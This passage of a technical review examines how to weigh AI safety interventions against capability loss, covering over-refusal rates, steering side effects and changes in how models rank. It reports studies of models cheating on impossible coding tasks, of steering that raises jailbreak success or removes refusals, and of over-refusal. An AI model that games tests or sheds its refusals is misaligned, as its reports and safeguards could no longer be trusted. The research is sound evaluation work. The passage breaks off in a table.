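Two over-refusal tests can give conflicting results for the same intervention. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed ALIGNBEAM, which makes a model safer using a smaller, safety-trained one. It generates three different openings, each a few tokens long, by blending the two models' next-token probabilities, with a weight $\alpha$ that controls the smaller model's influence. The original model then continues each opening alone, and a judge model picks the safest response.

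The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, refused as $\alpha$ increased. The harmful requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench. OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest measure over-refusal.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Unmodified | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 16.6 | 38.0 | 75.8 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 15.1 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 19.2 |
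| XSTest | 6.7 | 5.6 | 16.4 | 24.4 | 24.0 |

Refusal of harmful requests rises steeply with the weight and levels off by 0.50. Over-refusal rises by about 5 points on OR-Bench-Hard and then stays flat, but it more than triples on XSTest. A tester who allows 5 extra points of over-refusal can use a weight of 0.75 if they measure it on OR-Bench-Hard, and the model then refuses 90.4% of harmful requests. If they measure it on XSTest, they can use a weight of only 0.10, at which the model refuses 38.0%.

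Neither column is very reliable. XSTest contains harmful requests as well as harmless ones, and the researchers counted every refusal, so part of the rise is probably the model correctly refusing harmful requests. Results also varied between runs. In the paper's main run, the same settings as the 0.50 column gave a refusal rate of 40.0% on XSTest instead of 24.4%, and the unmodified model refused 11.0% of OR-Bench-Hard instead of 15.1%. Measured from 11.0%, a weight of 0.75 would add about 8 points and exceed the limit.

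The measured capability cost also depends on how testers detect refusals. Chawla and colleagues searched each response for 22 phrases, including "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". This method can count a helpful answer with a warning as a refusal, and it misses refusals that use other words. When they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the safety-trained model, the phrase search found refusals in 7.1% of responses to AdvBench, while a judge model rated 99.6% of the responses safe. The search found the same refusal rate on XSTest, which is probably far too low.

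### Extra computation

ALIGNBEAM lowered accuracy only slightly on task benchmarks, from 77.0% to 76.6% on GSM8K for a maths model and from 13.1% to 12.7% on a medical exam for a medical model. But it uses about twice the usual computation with one opening and five times with three, which are taxes of 100% and 400% on Leike's measure. A developer could use the same computation to draw several answers from the original model and keep the best, so the capability loss should be measured against that stronger baseline.

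Chawla and colleagues measured accuracy with one opening but safety with three, so the two sets of results don't come from the same setting. The medical model's accuracy was 13.1%, below what guessing would score on an exam with four or five options, which left little room to detect a loss of medical knowledge.

Computation is a useful measure for interventions that slow the model down but leave quality unchanged, but it does not measure lost quality. Testers should also separate computation used once, in training, from overhead like ALIGNBEAM's, which applies to every request.

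### Damage to other safety behaviours

Capability benchmarks can look fine while an intervention makes a model less safe, as Goyal and Daumé found when they steered against over-refusal. Li and Kasneci found the same problem with vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Steering towards these traits at standard strength lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.2 points, but raised the average jailbreak success rate by 10.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 17.8 on Qwen2.5-14B and 11.0 on Llama 3.1 8B. Even a vector that only made responses shorter raised the success rate by 8.0 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

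In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) mapped the side effects of steering across 67 behaviours in three models. For each model they found 47 to 52 vectors that reliably changed their target behaviour. They applied each vector at five strengths on a varied set of prompts, and a judge model scored every response for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. They recorded the results in a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour. Each entry is the slope of the measured behaviour's score against steering strength.

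Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. The effects were often asymmetric, so a tester can't infer the effect in one direction from the effect in the other. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

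A common shortcut is to check whether a vector points in a similar direction to the one that controls refusal. Li and Kasneci cite earlier work in which this similarity predicted the damage to safety. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between the similarity and the measured effect on refusal, so a low similarity is poor evidence that a vector is safe. Ong and colleagues' forecasting method, which needs only unsteered text, correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it ranked as largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method is accurate enough to help choose what to test, but not to replace testing.

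The matrix depends heavily on the judge. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but human raters reproduced the first judge's ordering on only four of the fifteen behaviours checked. Not every side effect is a cost, since a shorter or more expert-sounding answer may be better or worse depending on the user.

### Eleven measures at once

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making a model work a given concept into its answers, including two kinds of prompt and two of fine-tuning. The models were the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. The eleven side-effect measures covered fluency, relevance to the instruction, language understanding, knowledge, maths, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, jailbreak success and over-refusal.

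Yang and colleagues averaged the eleven measures and plotted the result against how clearly the concept appeared. On both models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than an ordinary prompt also had larger side effects. A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but the side-effect measures worsened by an average of 11 to 12 points out of 100. Someone who needs a very strong effect might reasonably accept that tradeoff.

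Individual measures ranked the methods differently. On the larger model, most of the rankings agreed fairly well, but the one based on over-refusal correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others. The choice of prompts also affected the results. When the researchers switched the smaller model's prompts from English to four other languages, 11 of 13 methods lost more relevance to the instruction. For HyperSteer, the loss rose from 0.34 to 0.72 on a two-point scale, although the concept was just as strong in the responses.

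Even with eleven measures, the suite could miss damage to difficult reasoning, because the maths problems came only from the easiest level and the knowledge test compared the probabilities of the answer options. The methods added concepts to text, so the results may not apply to suppressing harmful behaviour.

### Why a measured cost is an upper bound

The necessary cost of reaching a rate $u$ of unwanted behaviour is the lowest cost over every possible intervention, including those that nobody has invented:

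$$C^*_m(u) = \min\{\,C_m(i) : U_m(i) \le u\,\}.$$

Any intervention that reaches $u$ has at least the necessary capability cost. The measured cost of any such intervention is therefore an upper bound on the necessary cost, apart from sampling error, and a better method can lower that bound.

Li and Kasneci provide a good example of how far such a bound can fall. They suspected that part of each steering vector $v$ weakened refusals and contributed little to the intended trait. To remove that part, they trained a direction $\hat r$ of length one and subtracted the vector's component along it:

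$$v^* = v - \hat r\,(\hat r^\top v).$$

They then rescaled $v^*$ to the original length. The training was meant to find the direction whose removal best preserved refusals of harmful requests, while limiting changes to the steering effect and extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average jailbreak success rate.

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
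| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without the known refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Vector without the trained direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

On Qwen2.5-14B, the original vector seemed to lower jailbreak resistance by 17.8 points. Removing the refusal direction that earlier researchers had identified reduced the loss to 9.8 points. Removing the trained direction eliminated the loss, so the 9.8 points were not an unavoidable effect of steering, although the earlier result alone might have suggested they were. The corrected vectors kept, on average, 105% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 88% on Qwen2.5-14B and 113% on Llama. Models steered with them also resisted three kinds of attack that were not used in the training.

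Some of the improvement for Qwen2.5-14B may come from weaker steering. The jailbreak rates come from steering towards each trait, and in that direction this model's corrected vectors kept only about 75% of the effect. The other two models don't have this problem.

An upper bound on one kind of capability loss doesn't limit the others. The steering that left Qwen2.5-14B's MMLU score intact still lowered its TriviaQA score by 9.5 points. A large measured loss also doesn't prove that safety requires a large loss. Showing that would take a theoretical lower bound, or at least a long search by people trying to reduce the loss.

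### One weighted score or several limits

A tester with several cost measures can combine them into a weighted sum, $C = \sum_j w_j C_j$, or set a separate limit on each. The weighted sum is convenient because it gives one horizontal axis and one ranking. To test whether their conclusion depended on the weights, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets. When they drew the weights evenly from all the possibilities, prompting was not dominated by any other method in more than 99.8% of draws on each model. When a few measures carried most of the weight, the figure was 88.6% on the smaller model and 92.1% on the larger. The result is fairly robust, though not for a user who cares about only one or two measures.

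An average can hide a severe failure on one measure. If steering raised jailbreak success from 0% to 100% and left the other ten measures unchanged, the equal-weight score would be $1/11$, or about 0.09, which is better than A-PSR's 0.11 to 0.12. An average can also count one change many times. In Ong and colleagues' matrix, a single pattern, roughly a shift between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation, so adding up dozens of those behaviours would mostly measure verbosity.

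With a separate limit $c_j$ on each cost, the frontier becomes

$$F_m(c_1, \ldots, c_k) = \min\{\,U_m(i) : C_{m,j}(i) \le c_j \text{ for every } j\,\}.$$

Li and Kasneci's experiments show why each important side effect needs a limit, since optimisation tends to worsen any that the tester leaves out. With both of their limits in place, the corrected corrigibility vector raised jailbreak success on Llama by 1.6 points compared with the unsteered model. Without the limit on over-refusal, that gap shrank to 0.2 points, but false refusals rose by 13.2 points. With neither limit, false refusals rose by 50.4 points and the steering effect reversed.

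The more limits a setting must meet, the more likely it is to fail one by chance. If a harmless setting has a 5% chance of failing each of eleven limits through noise alone, and the errors are independent, it will fail at least one with probability $1 - 0.95^{11}$, or about 43%. Results also depend on where a limit is set. When Li and Kasneci allowed a larger change in the power-seeking effect on Qwen2.5-14B, the reduction in jailbreak success relative to the unsteered model grew from 2.7 to 4.0 points, but the steering effect shrank from 1.52 to 0.65 points.

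For a safety test, the best compromise is probably to put one main capability on the horizontal axis and set limits on over-refusal, computation and damage to other safety behaviours. The tester should fix these limits in advance, allowing for sampling error, and publish every component so that readers can apply their own priorities. A weighted score is still useful for comparing the settings that meet the limits, as long as reasonable changes to the weights don't reverse the ranking.

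## When the two rankings of models disagree

Two models change places when the one that starts worse improves by more than the gap between them. Let $d_i$ be model $i$'s default rate of unwanted behaviour and $r_i$ the reduction that an intervention achieves at the chosen capability cost. The final rate is then $d_i - r_i$. If model $i$ is worse than model $j$ by default, it ends up better exactly when

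$$r_i - r_j > d_i - d_j.$$

The invented models A and B start at rates of 10% and 20%, where lower is safer. With a capability loss of 1 point, intervention reduces A's rate to 8% and B's to 9%, so A still ranks as safer. With a loss of 4 points, A's rate falls to 6% and B's to 2%, so B ranks as safer.

It isn't enough for an intervention to work better on the worse model. Measured in percentage points, most interventions do, because the worse model has more unwanted behaviour to remove. If an intervention removes the same share $k$ from every model, each final rate is $(1-k)d_i$, and the order never changes. If the shares differ, the worse model overtakes when

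$$\frac{d_i}{d_j} < \frac{1-k_j}{1-k_i}.$$

If model $i$ starts with twice its rival's rate of unwanted behaviour and the intervention halves the rival's rate, the intervention must cut model $i$'s rate by more than three quarters for the two rankings to disagree.

### Comparing many models

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, the share of pairs that change order is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.6 means that one pair in five is reversed.

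A more extreme kind of disagreement occurs when models with high default rates tend to have *low* final rates. Writing $f = d - r$ for the final rates,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(d, f) = \operatorname{Var}(d) - \operatorname{Cov}(d, r),$$

so the correlation between default and final rates is negative only if $\operatorname{Cov}(d,r)$ exceeds $\operatorname{Var}(d)$. In other words, a straight line fitted to the reductions against the default rates must have a slope above 1. An intervention that removes 60% of every model's unwanted behaviour has a slope of 0.6. The prompt that Askell and colleagues tested seems to have passed this threshold within one family of models, since it appeared to reverse the relationship between model size and toxicity.

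Noise can make the slope look steep. Suppose ten models all have a true default rate of 20% and an intervention lowers each to 10%. With 200 prompts per model, the measured default rates will have a standard error of about 2.8 points. Models whose default score is high by chance will seem to improve most, because the tester calculates the reduction from that same score. The fitted slope will be about 1 on average, although the models are identical. A tester can avoid this by measuring the default twice on separate prompts, using one result as $d$ and the other to calculate $r$.

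### Unequal preparation

The two rankings probably disagree most often because developers put different amounts of work into safety before release. Suppose a model would have had a rate of $b_i$ without safety training, and its developer's training removed $p_i$. The default rate is then $b_i - p_i$. If a tester's intervention largely repeats the developer's work, for example by training the model to refuse requests that a better-prepared model already refuses, it will help the unprepared model a lot and the prepared one very little. Differences in $p_i$ matter much less after the intervention, so the final ranking can be quite different from the default one.

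Preparation can also make an intervention work better. A base model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may ignore an instruction to be safe, while a finished assistant follows it, so the instruction widens the assistant's lead. Unequal preparation therefore reverses the ranking mainly when the intervention can supply what the less prepared model lacks. Further training is more likely to do this than a short instruction.

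### Final rates near zero

A successful intervention may bring every model's failure rate close to zero, and the remaining order is then mostly noise. Suppose two models have true failure rates of 1% and 2% after the intervention, and the tester sends each 200 prompts. The tester can expect about two failures from the first model and four from the second. The measured order will be wrong about 15% of the time, and the models will tie about 12% of the time.

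A tester needs about 1,200 prompts per model to separate rates of 1% and 2% by two standard errors, but only about 100 to separate 10% and 20%. A test that was large enough for the default ranking can therefore be far too small for the frontier ranking. Reporting models as tied is better than ranking them when the test is too small to separate them.

### Fine-tuning 61 models before testing them

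The largest experiment on equal preparation measured capability. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 open models from six families, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, on 24 benchmarks. They tested each model as supplied, then fine-tuned it on training data for each benchmark and tested it again, for a total of 1,464 fine-tuned models. For each benchmark, every model got the same data, five passes through it and a choice of three learning rates. They used a separate validation set to choose which version to test.

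Fine-tuning raised the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to 12%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a weaker kind of preparation, raised the average tau only to 0.61.

Sampling noise explains little of this. When Zhang and colleagues treated statistically indistinguishable models as tied, the averages were 0.58 and 0.77.

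These figures measure how closely the rankings from different capability benchmarks match each other, not how closely default rankings match rankings after fine-tuning. None of the benchmarks tested harmful behaviour. The average would rise if every model kept its exact rank on one benchmark and the other rankings changed to match it, but it could also rise if models changed places on all 24.

The paper charts how models rank on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, by default and after fine-tuning. By a rough count from the chart, about 465 of the 1,830 pairs of models changed order, which gives a tau of about 0.49. The paper doesn't itself report a tau between default and fine-tuned rankings on the same benchmark.

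| Model | Default rank | Rank after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 5 |
| Yi-9B | 7 | 23 |
| Pythia-12B | 23 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 24 | 4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 40 | 10 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 50 | 14 |

Ranked by default behaviour, Qwen1.5-14B came just below a version of the 2019 model GPT-2 with about one fortieth as many parameters. Qwen1.5-14B had surely learned more facts than GPT-2, so it was probably failing to answer in the expected form.

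NQ-Open is an extreme case. It had the lowest average agreement with the other benchmarks by default, at 0.23, which rose to 0.74 after fine-tuning. Most of the other benchmarks would presumably show fewer swaps. The count of swaps is also approximate, because the chart orders statistically tied models to match a second benchmark as closely as possible.

A different default measurement predicted the later rankings better. For base models, the ranking by perplexity (a rescaled form of cross-entropy loss) before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. For instruction-tuned models, the average was 0.51. A default test can therefore predict well what a model could achieve if the test's results depend little on preparation, although nobody has shown that a similar test exists for safety.

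Much of the agreement also comes from large models beating small ones. Among models of similar size it was lower.

| Parameters (billions) | Tau between benchmarks, default | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

People choosing a model usually compare models of similar size. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still rank about 36% of pairs in opposite orders after equal preparation, so the overall figure of 0.76 is too optimistic for that decision.

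### Equal preparation by reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning all models on the same examples may not prepare them equally well, because the result depends on which examples the tester picks. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn. Its accuracy on one set of maths problems varied by more than 16 points.

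Their alternative needs only one labelled example. The model first trains on that example by reinforcement learning, which mainly teaches it the form of the task. It then answers the benchmark's questions many times, without being shown the correct answers, and gets a reward for agreeing with its majority answer. Using a different labelled example changed accuracy by less than a point.

Wang and Heckel applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several models that other groups had fine-tuned from it for reasoning. By default, the fine-tuned models led the base model by an average of 27 points. After equal preparation, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of them. The models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs kept a consistent lead.

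Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task. That's plausible, but the base model also received reinforcement learning on maths problems, much like the training that had improved its rivals. The smaller gap could mean that a second round of such training adds less than the first. The default scores came from earlier papers and the later scores from Wang and Heckel's own runs, so differences in testing may also explain part of the 27 points. Training on the test questions doesn't seem to have distorted the results much, since accuracy was nearly the same on questions the researchers held back.

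### Overtaking during fine-tuning

Two models can also change order as fine-tuning goes on. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Second Run*, compared their own model, 801-30B-A3B, with Qwen3-30B-A3B on BFCL, a test of whether a model calls software functions correctly. They fine-tuned both on the same data and fitted a line to each model's scores:

$$s(N) = b + k\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0},$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $N_0$ is the number at the first checkpoint, $b$ is the fitted score at that checkpoint and $k$ is the gain for each tenfold increase in training.

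| Model | Score at step 55 | Score at step 3,485 | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 801-30B-A3B | 31.3 | 48.7 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40.0 | 46.3 | 3.3 |

From step 697 onwards, 801-30B-A3B led at every checkpoint the two models shared. A tester with a small training budget would therefore have ranked them the other way round.

One model overtook the other between short and long fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, 801-30B-A3B was already ahead on a general set of 13 benchmarks, by 73.1 to 66.2. The researchers also fine-tuned six base models on the same 6.33 billion tokens, and the order of their average scores didn't change, although some of the benchmarks differed before and after.

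Individual benchmarks did show changes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two that appear in both sets.

| Base model | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after | MMLU-Pro, before | MMLU-Pro, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.0 | 98.4 | 67.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.6 | 96.4 | 45.2 | 77.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 76.0 | 96.8 | 59.3 | 76.6 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 74.0 | 97.2 | 69.1 | 79.2 |
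| 801-30B-A3B | 73.2 | 98.4 | 68.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 36.2 | 84.8 | 43.6 | 72.6 |

On MATH-500, fine-tuning exactly reversed the order of the four models ranked between Qwen3.5 and Gemma. If wrong answers are treated as the unwanted behaviour, the slope of reduction against default rate is about 1.5 for these four. A slope above 1 means that the default and fine-tuned rates are negatively correlated. For all six models the slope is about 0.7, because Gemma was far behind the others both before and after fine-tuning.

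The reversal is weak evidence that the four models respond differently to training. Their scores were within 3.4 points of one another before fine-tuning and within 2 points after, when all were near the maximum. With 500 problems, the standard error of each score was about 2 points before fine-tuning and a little under 1 point after. The sampling settings also differed between the two tests.

Closely matched candidates cause the same problem when a developer is choosing between checkpoints of one model. *No Second Run* reports the Spearman correlation, a measure of how well two rankings agree, between checkpoints' base scores and their scores after a short fine-tuning run. The correlation was 0.80 for 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 for 10 later ones. Some of the later disagreement is probably chance, because those checkpoints' base scores spanned only 1.2 points, compared with 2.7 for the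 earlier group, and the researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once. But the later checkpoints' base scores had almost stopped rising while their scores after fine-tuning rose by more than 2 points, so the default test missed some real progress.

### Unprocessing in fairness research

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have already had to compare models with different starting points. For example, a model that predicts whether a person's income is above some level may make more errors for some racial groups than for others. A common aim is to bring the groups' error rates closer together without losing much accuracy.

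One simple method, postprocessing, leaves the model's scores unchanged and chooses a separate cut-off for each group. Researchers later reported better trade-offs with many newer, more elaborate methods. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) identified two problems with those comparisons. The new methods often started from a different underlying model, and they were often allowed to leave some difference in error rates between groups, while postprocessing had to remove all of it.

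An invented example shows how this can mislead. Model A has no fairness constraint, and a researcher has trained model B with one.

| Model | Accuracy | Difference in error rates between groups |
|---|---|---|
| A, as trained | 82% | 30 points |
| A, postprocessed to equal error rates | 77% | 0 points |
| B, as trained | 79% | 10 points |
| B, unprocessed | 80.5% | 25 points |
| A, postprocessed to B's level | 80.5% | 10 points |

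The first three rows make B look like a useful advance, since it is fairer than A and more accurate than the postprocessed version of A. None of the three dominates another. Cruz and Hardt's procedure makes the models comparable:

1. Take B's scores and choose the cut-offs that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. They call this unprocessing, and it yields the unconstrained model hidden inside B.
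2. Compare that model with A. Both are now unconstrained, and A is more accurate.
3. Postprocess A until its difference in error rates matches B's original level. A now has the same difference as B and higher accuracy.

B looked better because it was compared with a version of A that had to meet a stricter constraint. In other cases, the newer method may have started from a better underlying model.

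Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models in each of 11 test scenarios. In each scenario, they unprocessed all the models, picked the most accurate and postprocessed it to every level of fairness. That model matched or beat all the others at every level, within the margin of error. On three of the five main datasets, the model they picked came from a fairness method, which had helped by producing more accurate scores.

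In these experiments, the ranking of unconstrained models was a good guide to their ranking under any constraint. Theory supports this, because postprocessing scores that are close to the best possible predictions gives close to the best possible trade-off. Cruz and Hardt tested only tables of survey data, where standard methods probably get close to the best possible predictions. Nothing similar guarantees that the language model with the best default score will have the best frontier.

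Safety comparisons can easily contain the same two errors. A researcher might test a new method on one model and a standard method on another, or let the new method reduce capability more than the standard one does. Testing both methods on both models at the same loss of capability would avoid both errors. Unprocessing is harder to apply to language models, because changing a cut-off can exactly undo an earlier change, but no simple operation undoes a language model's safety training.

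### Default and steered orders in safety tests

Steering a model to stop refusing is a rough equivalent of unprocessing. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) did this to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. By default, all three complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, so they were hardly distinguishable on a default test. With the two best methods, steering closed more than half the distance to full compliance on Llama and Qwen, but not on Gemma. Gemma's refusals were therefore harder to remove by these methods, a difference that was not visible in the default rates.

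They also steered the models towards less bias and less hallucination, in a set-up close to a frontier test. They searched over layers and strengths separately for each model and each of five steering methods. To roughly limit side effects, they discarded settings that changed the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount. Their effectiveness score is the share of the remaining errors that steering removes, averaged over the tests for each behaviour. This score corresponds to $k$ in the condition for a reversal, so it limits which reversals are possible.

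For bias, effectiveness stayed below 20% even when steering worked. On any one test, a steered model with $k = 0.2$ could overtake an unimproved model only if its default error rate was less than $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times the other model's.

The rankings could reverse more easily for hallucination. On questions about facts from Wikipedia, steering did almost nothing for Gemma or Qwen but improved Llama's accuracy by roughly 50%. If that means steering removed about half of Llama's errors, Llama could end up with a lower hallucination rate than a model that started at only a little more than half of Llama's rate.

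The steering method also affects which model seems to respond best. The table shows effectiveness on bias divided by the average change in the other behaviours tested, so a higher figure means more improvement per unit of side effect.

| Steering method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| CAA | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| DIM | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
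| LAT | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |
| PCA | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |

Llama ranks as the most correctable of the three models under CAA but the least correctable under LAT. These ratios are unstable because the improvements are small, but the contrast is large. The best method varied less within the Qwen-2.5 family, where LAT had the best ratio on bias at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Steering can also reorder models on behaviours it wasn't meant to change. When Siu and colleagues steered models away from contradicting the supplied text, Gemma's political answers moved left and Llama's moved right.

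Several experiments described earlier measured rates of unwanted behaviour in two or three models before and after the same intervention. In the first group of experiments, the change in jailbreak success was a side effect of the intervention.

| Intervention and measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected steering vectors, jailbreak success (Li and Kasneci) | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 2.3% |
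| | Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 7.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 15.7% |
| Instruction not to cheat, impossible coding problems (*Reward Hacking*) | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Option to stop, conflicting SWE-bench tasks (*ImpossibleBench*) | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | much smaller fall |
| | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |

The order of the models stays the same in the first two groups. In Li and Kasneci's results, models with higher default rates had larger reductions, but the slope was about 0.4, well below the threshold of 1 above which the order would reverse. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Llama 3.1 8B was more resistant to harmful requests than Qwen2.5 7B both before and after preference training.

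The order does change in *ImpossibleBench*, where GPT-5 had the highest cheating rate of the three models before they were given the option to stop and the lowest afterwards. Its rate went from 5 points above o3's to 3 points below. Both gaps are small. With 300 tasks per model, for example, the standard error would be about 4 points for the first gap and 2.5 points for the second, or somewhat less if both models tend to cheat on the same tasks. GPT-5's move past Claude Opus 4.1 is better supported, because the option to stop had so little effect on Opus.

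Steering lowered the unsafe rate of every reasoning model in *Chain of Risk*, but that alone doesn't show whether their ranking changed. The ranking reverses more clearly among models pretrained on different amounts of toxic text, though that setting is narrower.

The table covers only eight models, with at most three under any one intervention. Random shuffling would leave three models in their original order one time in six, and two models half the time. Even ten models would give only a rough estimate, since two unrelated rankings of ten often have a tau as far from zero as 0.25. With about 30 models, the typical chance value falls to 0.13. The 32 open models that Li, Zhen and colleagues ranked by default would be enough for a useful test if someone applied the same interventions to all of them and compared the results at equal loss of capability.

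## A documented reversal in models trained on toxic text

The default ranking of models can reverse when the same interventions are applied to each, even if the models share a developer and an architecture. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained small language models on different amounts of abusive text. Models trained on more of it were generally more toxic by default. After steering, they were less toxic than the model trained only on clean text.

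### Six mixtures of training text

The models used the design of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the same open family as OLMo 3. The researchers trained each one on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web pages with most abusive and low-quality text filtered out. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, varying its share of the mixture from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%. They trained two models on each mixture, with different random seeds.

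Every model trained on the same amount of clean text, so none could do worse because it had seen less. But models given more 4chan text also trained for longer, on up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion.

To measure toxicity, Li and colleagues took 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. Toxigen contains benign and hateful statements about 13 demographic groups. Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences chosen to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2. Google's Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the models' continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text. They measured capability by cross-entropy loss on a sample of web text.

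The main intervention was a form of activation steering that shifts the outputs of chosen attention heads. The researchers steered 30 of each model's 384 heads, at strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong). They also tried supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text.

### Why a rare concept might be harder to steer

Removing toxic text from pretraining data can also make a model worse at recognising toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), a toxicity filter that removed 9% of a large text collection lowered a combined score for toxic generation by about 18% and a score for identifying toxic text by about 1%. The second effect is small, but Li and colleagues suspected it mattered for what developers do after pretraining.

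In Young's theory, the accidental overlap between safety and capability depends on a model's width. Li and colleagues proposed that, at a fixed width, it also depends on the training data. A concept that appears more often in the data would get a more separate direction, so steering could suppress it with less damage to other concepts.

They defined the entanglement of a concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

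$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another.

They first tested the idea on a tiny transformer with four dimensions. Its training data came from three simple random processes with four states each, which gave it 12 features to represent. For $N$ features in $M$ dimensions, the largest overlap can't be lower than

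$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}} = \sqrt{\frac{8}{44}} \approx 0.43.$$

The researchers varied how much data one of the processes contributed, and trained ten toy models on each mixture. When that process was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8. These results give no reason to expect entanglement to keep falling once a feature is as common as the others.

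Research on factual knowledge provides some independent support. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. They counted how often the two names occurred together in the training data, and measured how well a simple linear map reproduced the model's recall of the relation. The count had a correlation of 0.82 with one measure of the map's quality. In a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, a good linear map reliably appeared once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 4,000 times on average. Toxicity isn't a relation between two names, so this supports the general idea more than the claim about toxicity.

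Li and colleagues fitted a probe to every attention head in two Olmo models, one trained without 4chan text and one trained with 25%. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, and these were trained to tell toxic Toxigen statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was about 0.9 points higher in the model trained with 4chan text (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). That model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters because the steering method uses only the best 30. Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, the researchers counted about 11 toxic ones in the model trained with 4chan text and 6 in the other.

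A direction that a probe uses to separate toxic from harmless text accurately could still overlap with other concepts, and the researchers never calculated their entanglement measure for the Olmo models. They also ran the probe comparison on the model trained with 25% toxic text, although steering worked best at 10%. The models kept getting better at identifying toxic statements as the share of 4chan text rose, but steering became less effective beyond 10%, so better recognition of toxicity is at most part of the explanation for how well steering works.

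### Clean text against 10% toxic text

The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% toxic text. Lower is better in every column.

| Intervention | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% toxic | Real Toxicity Prompts, clean | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
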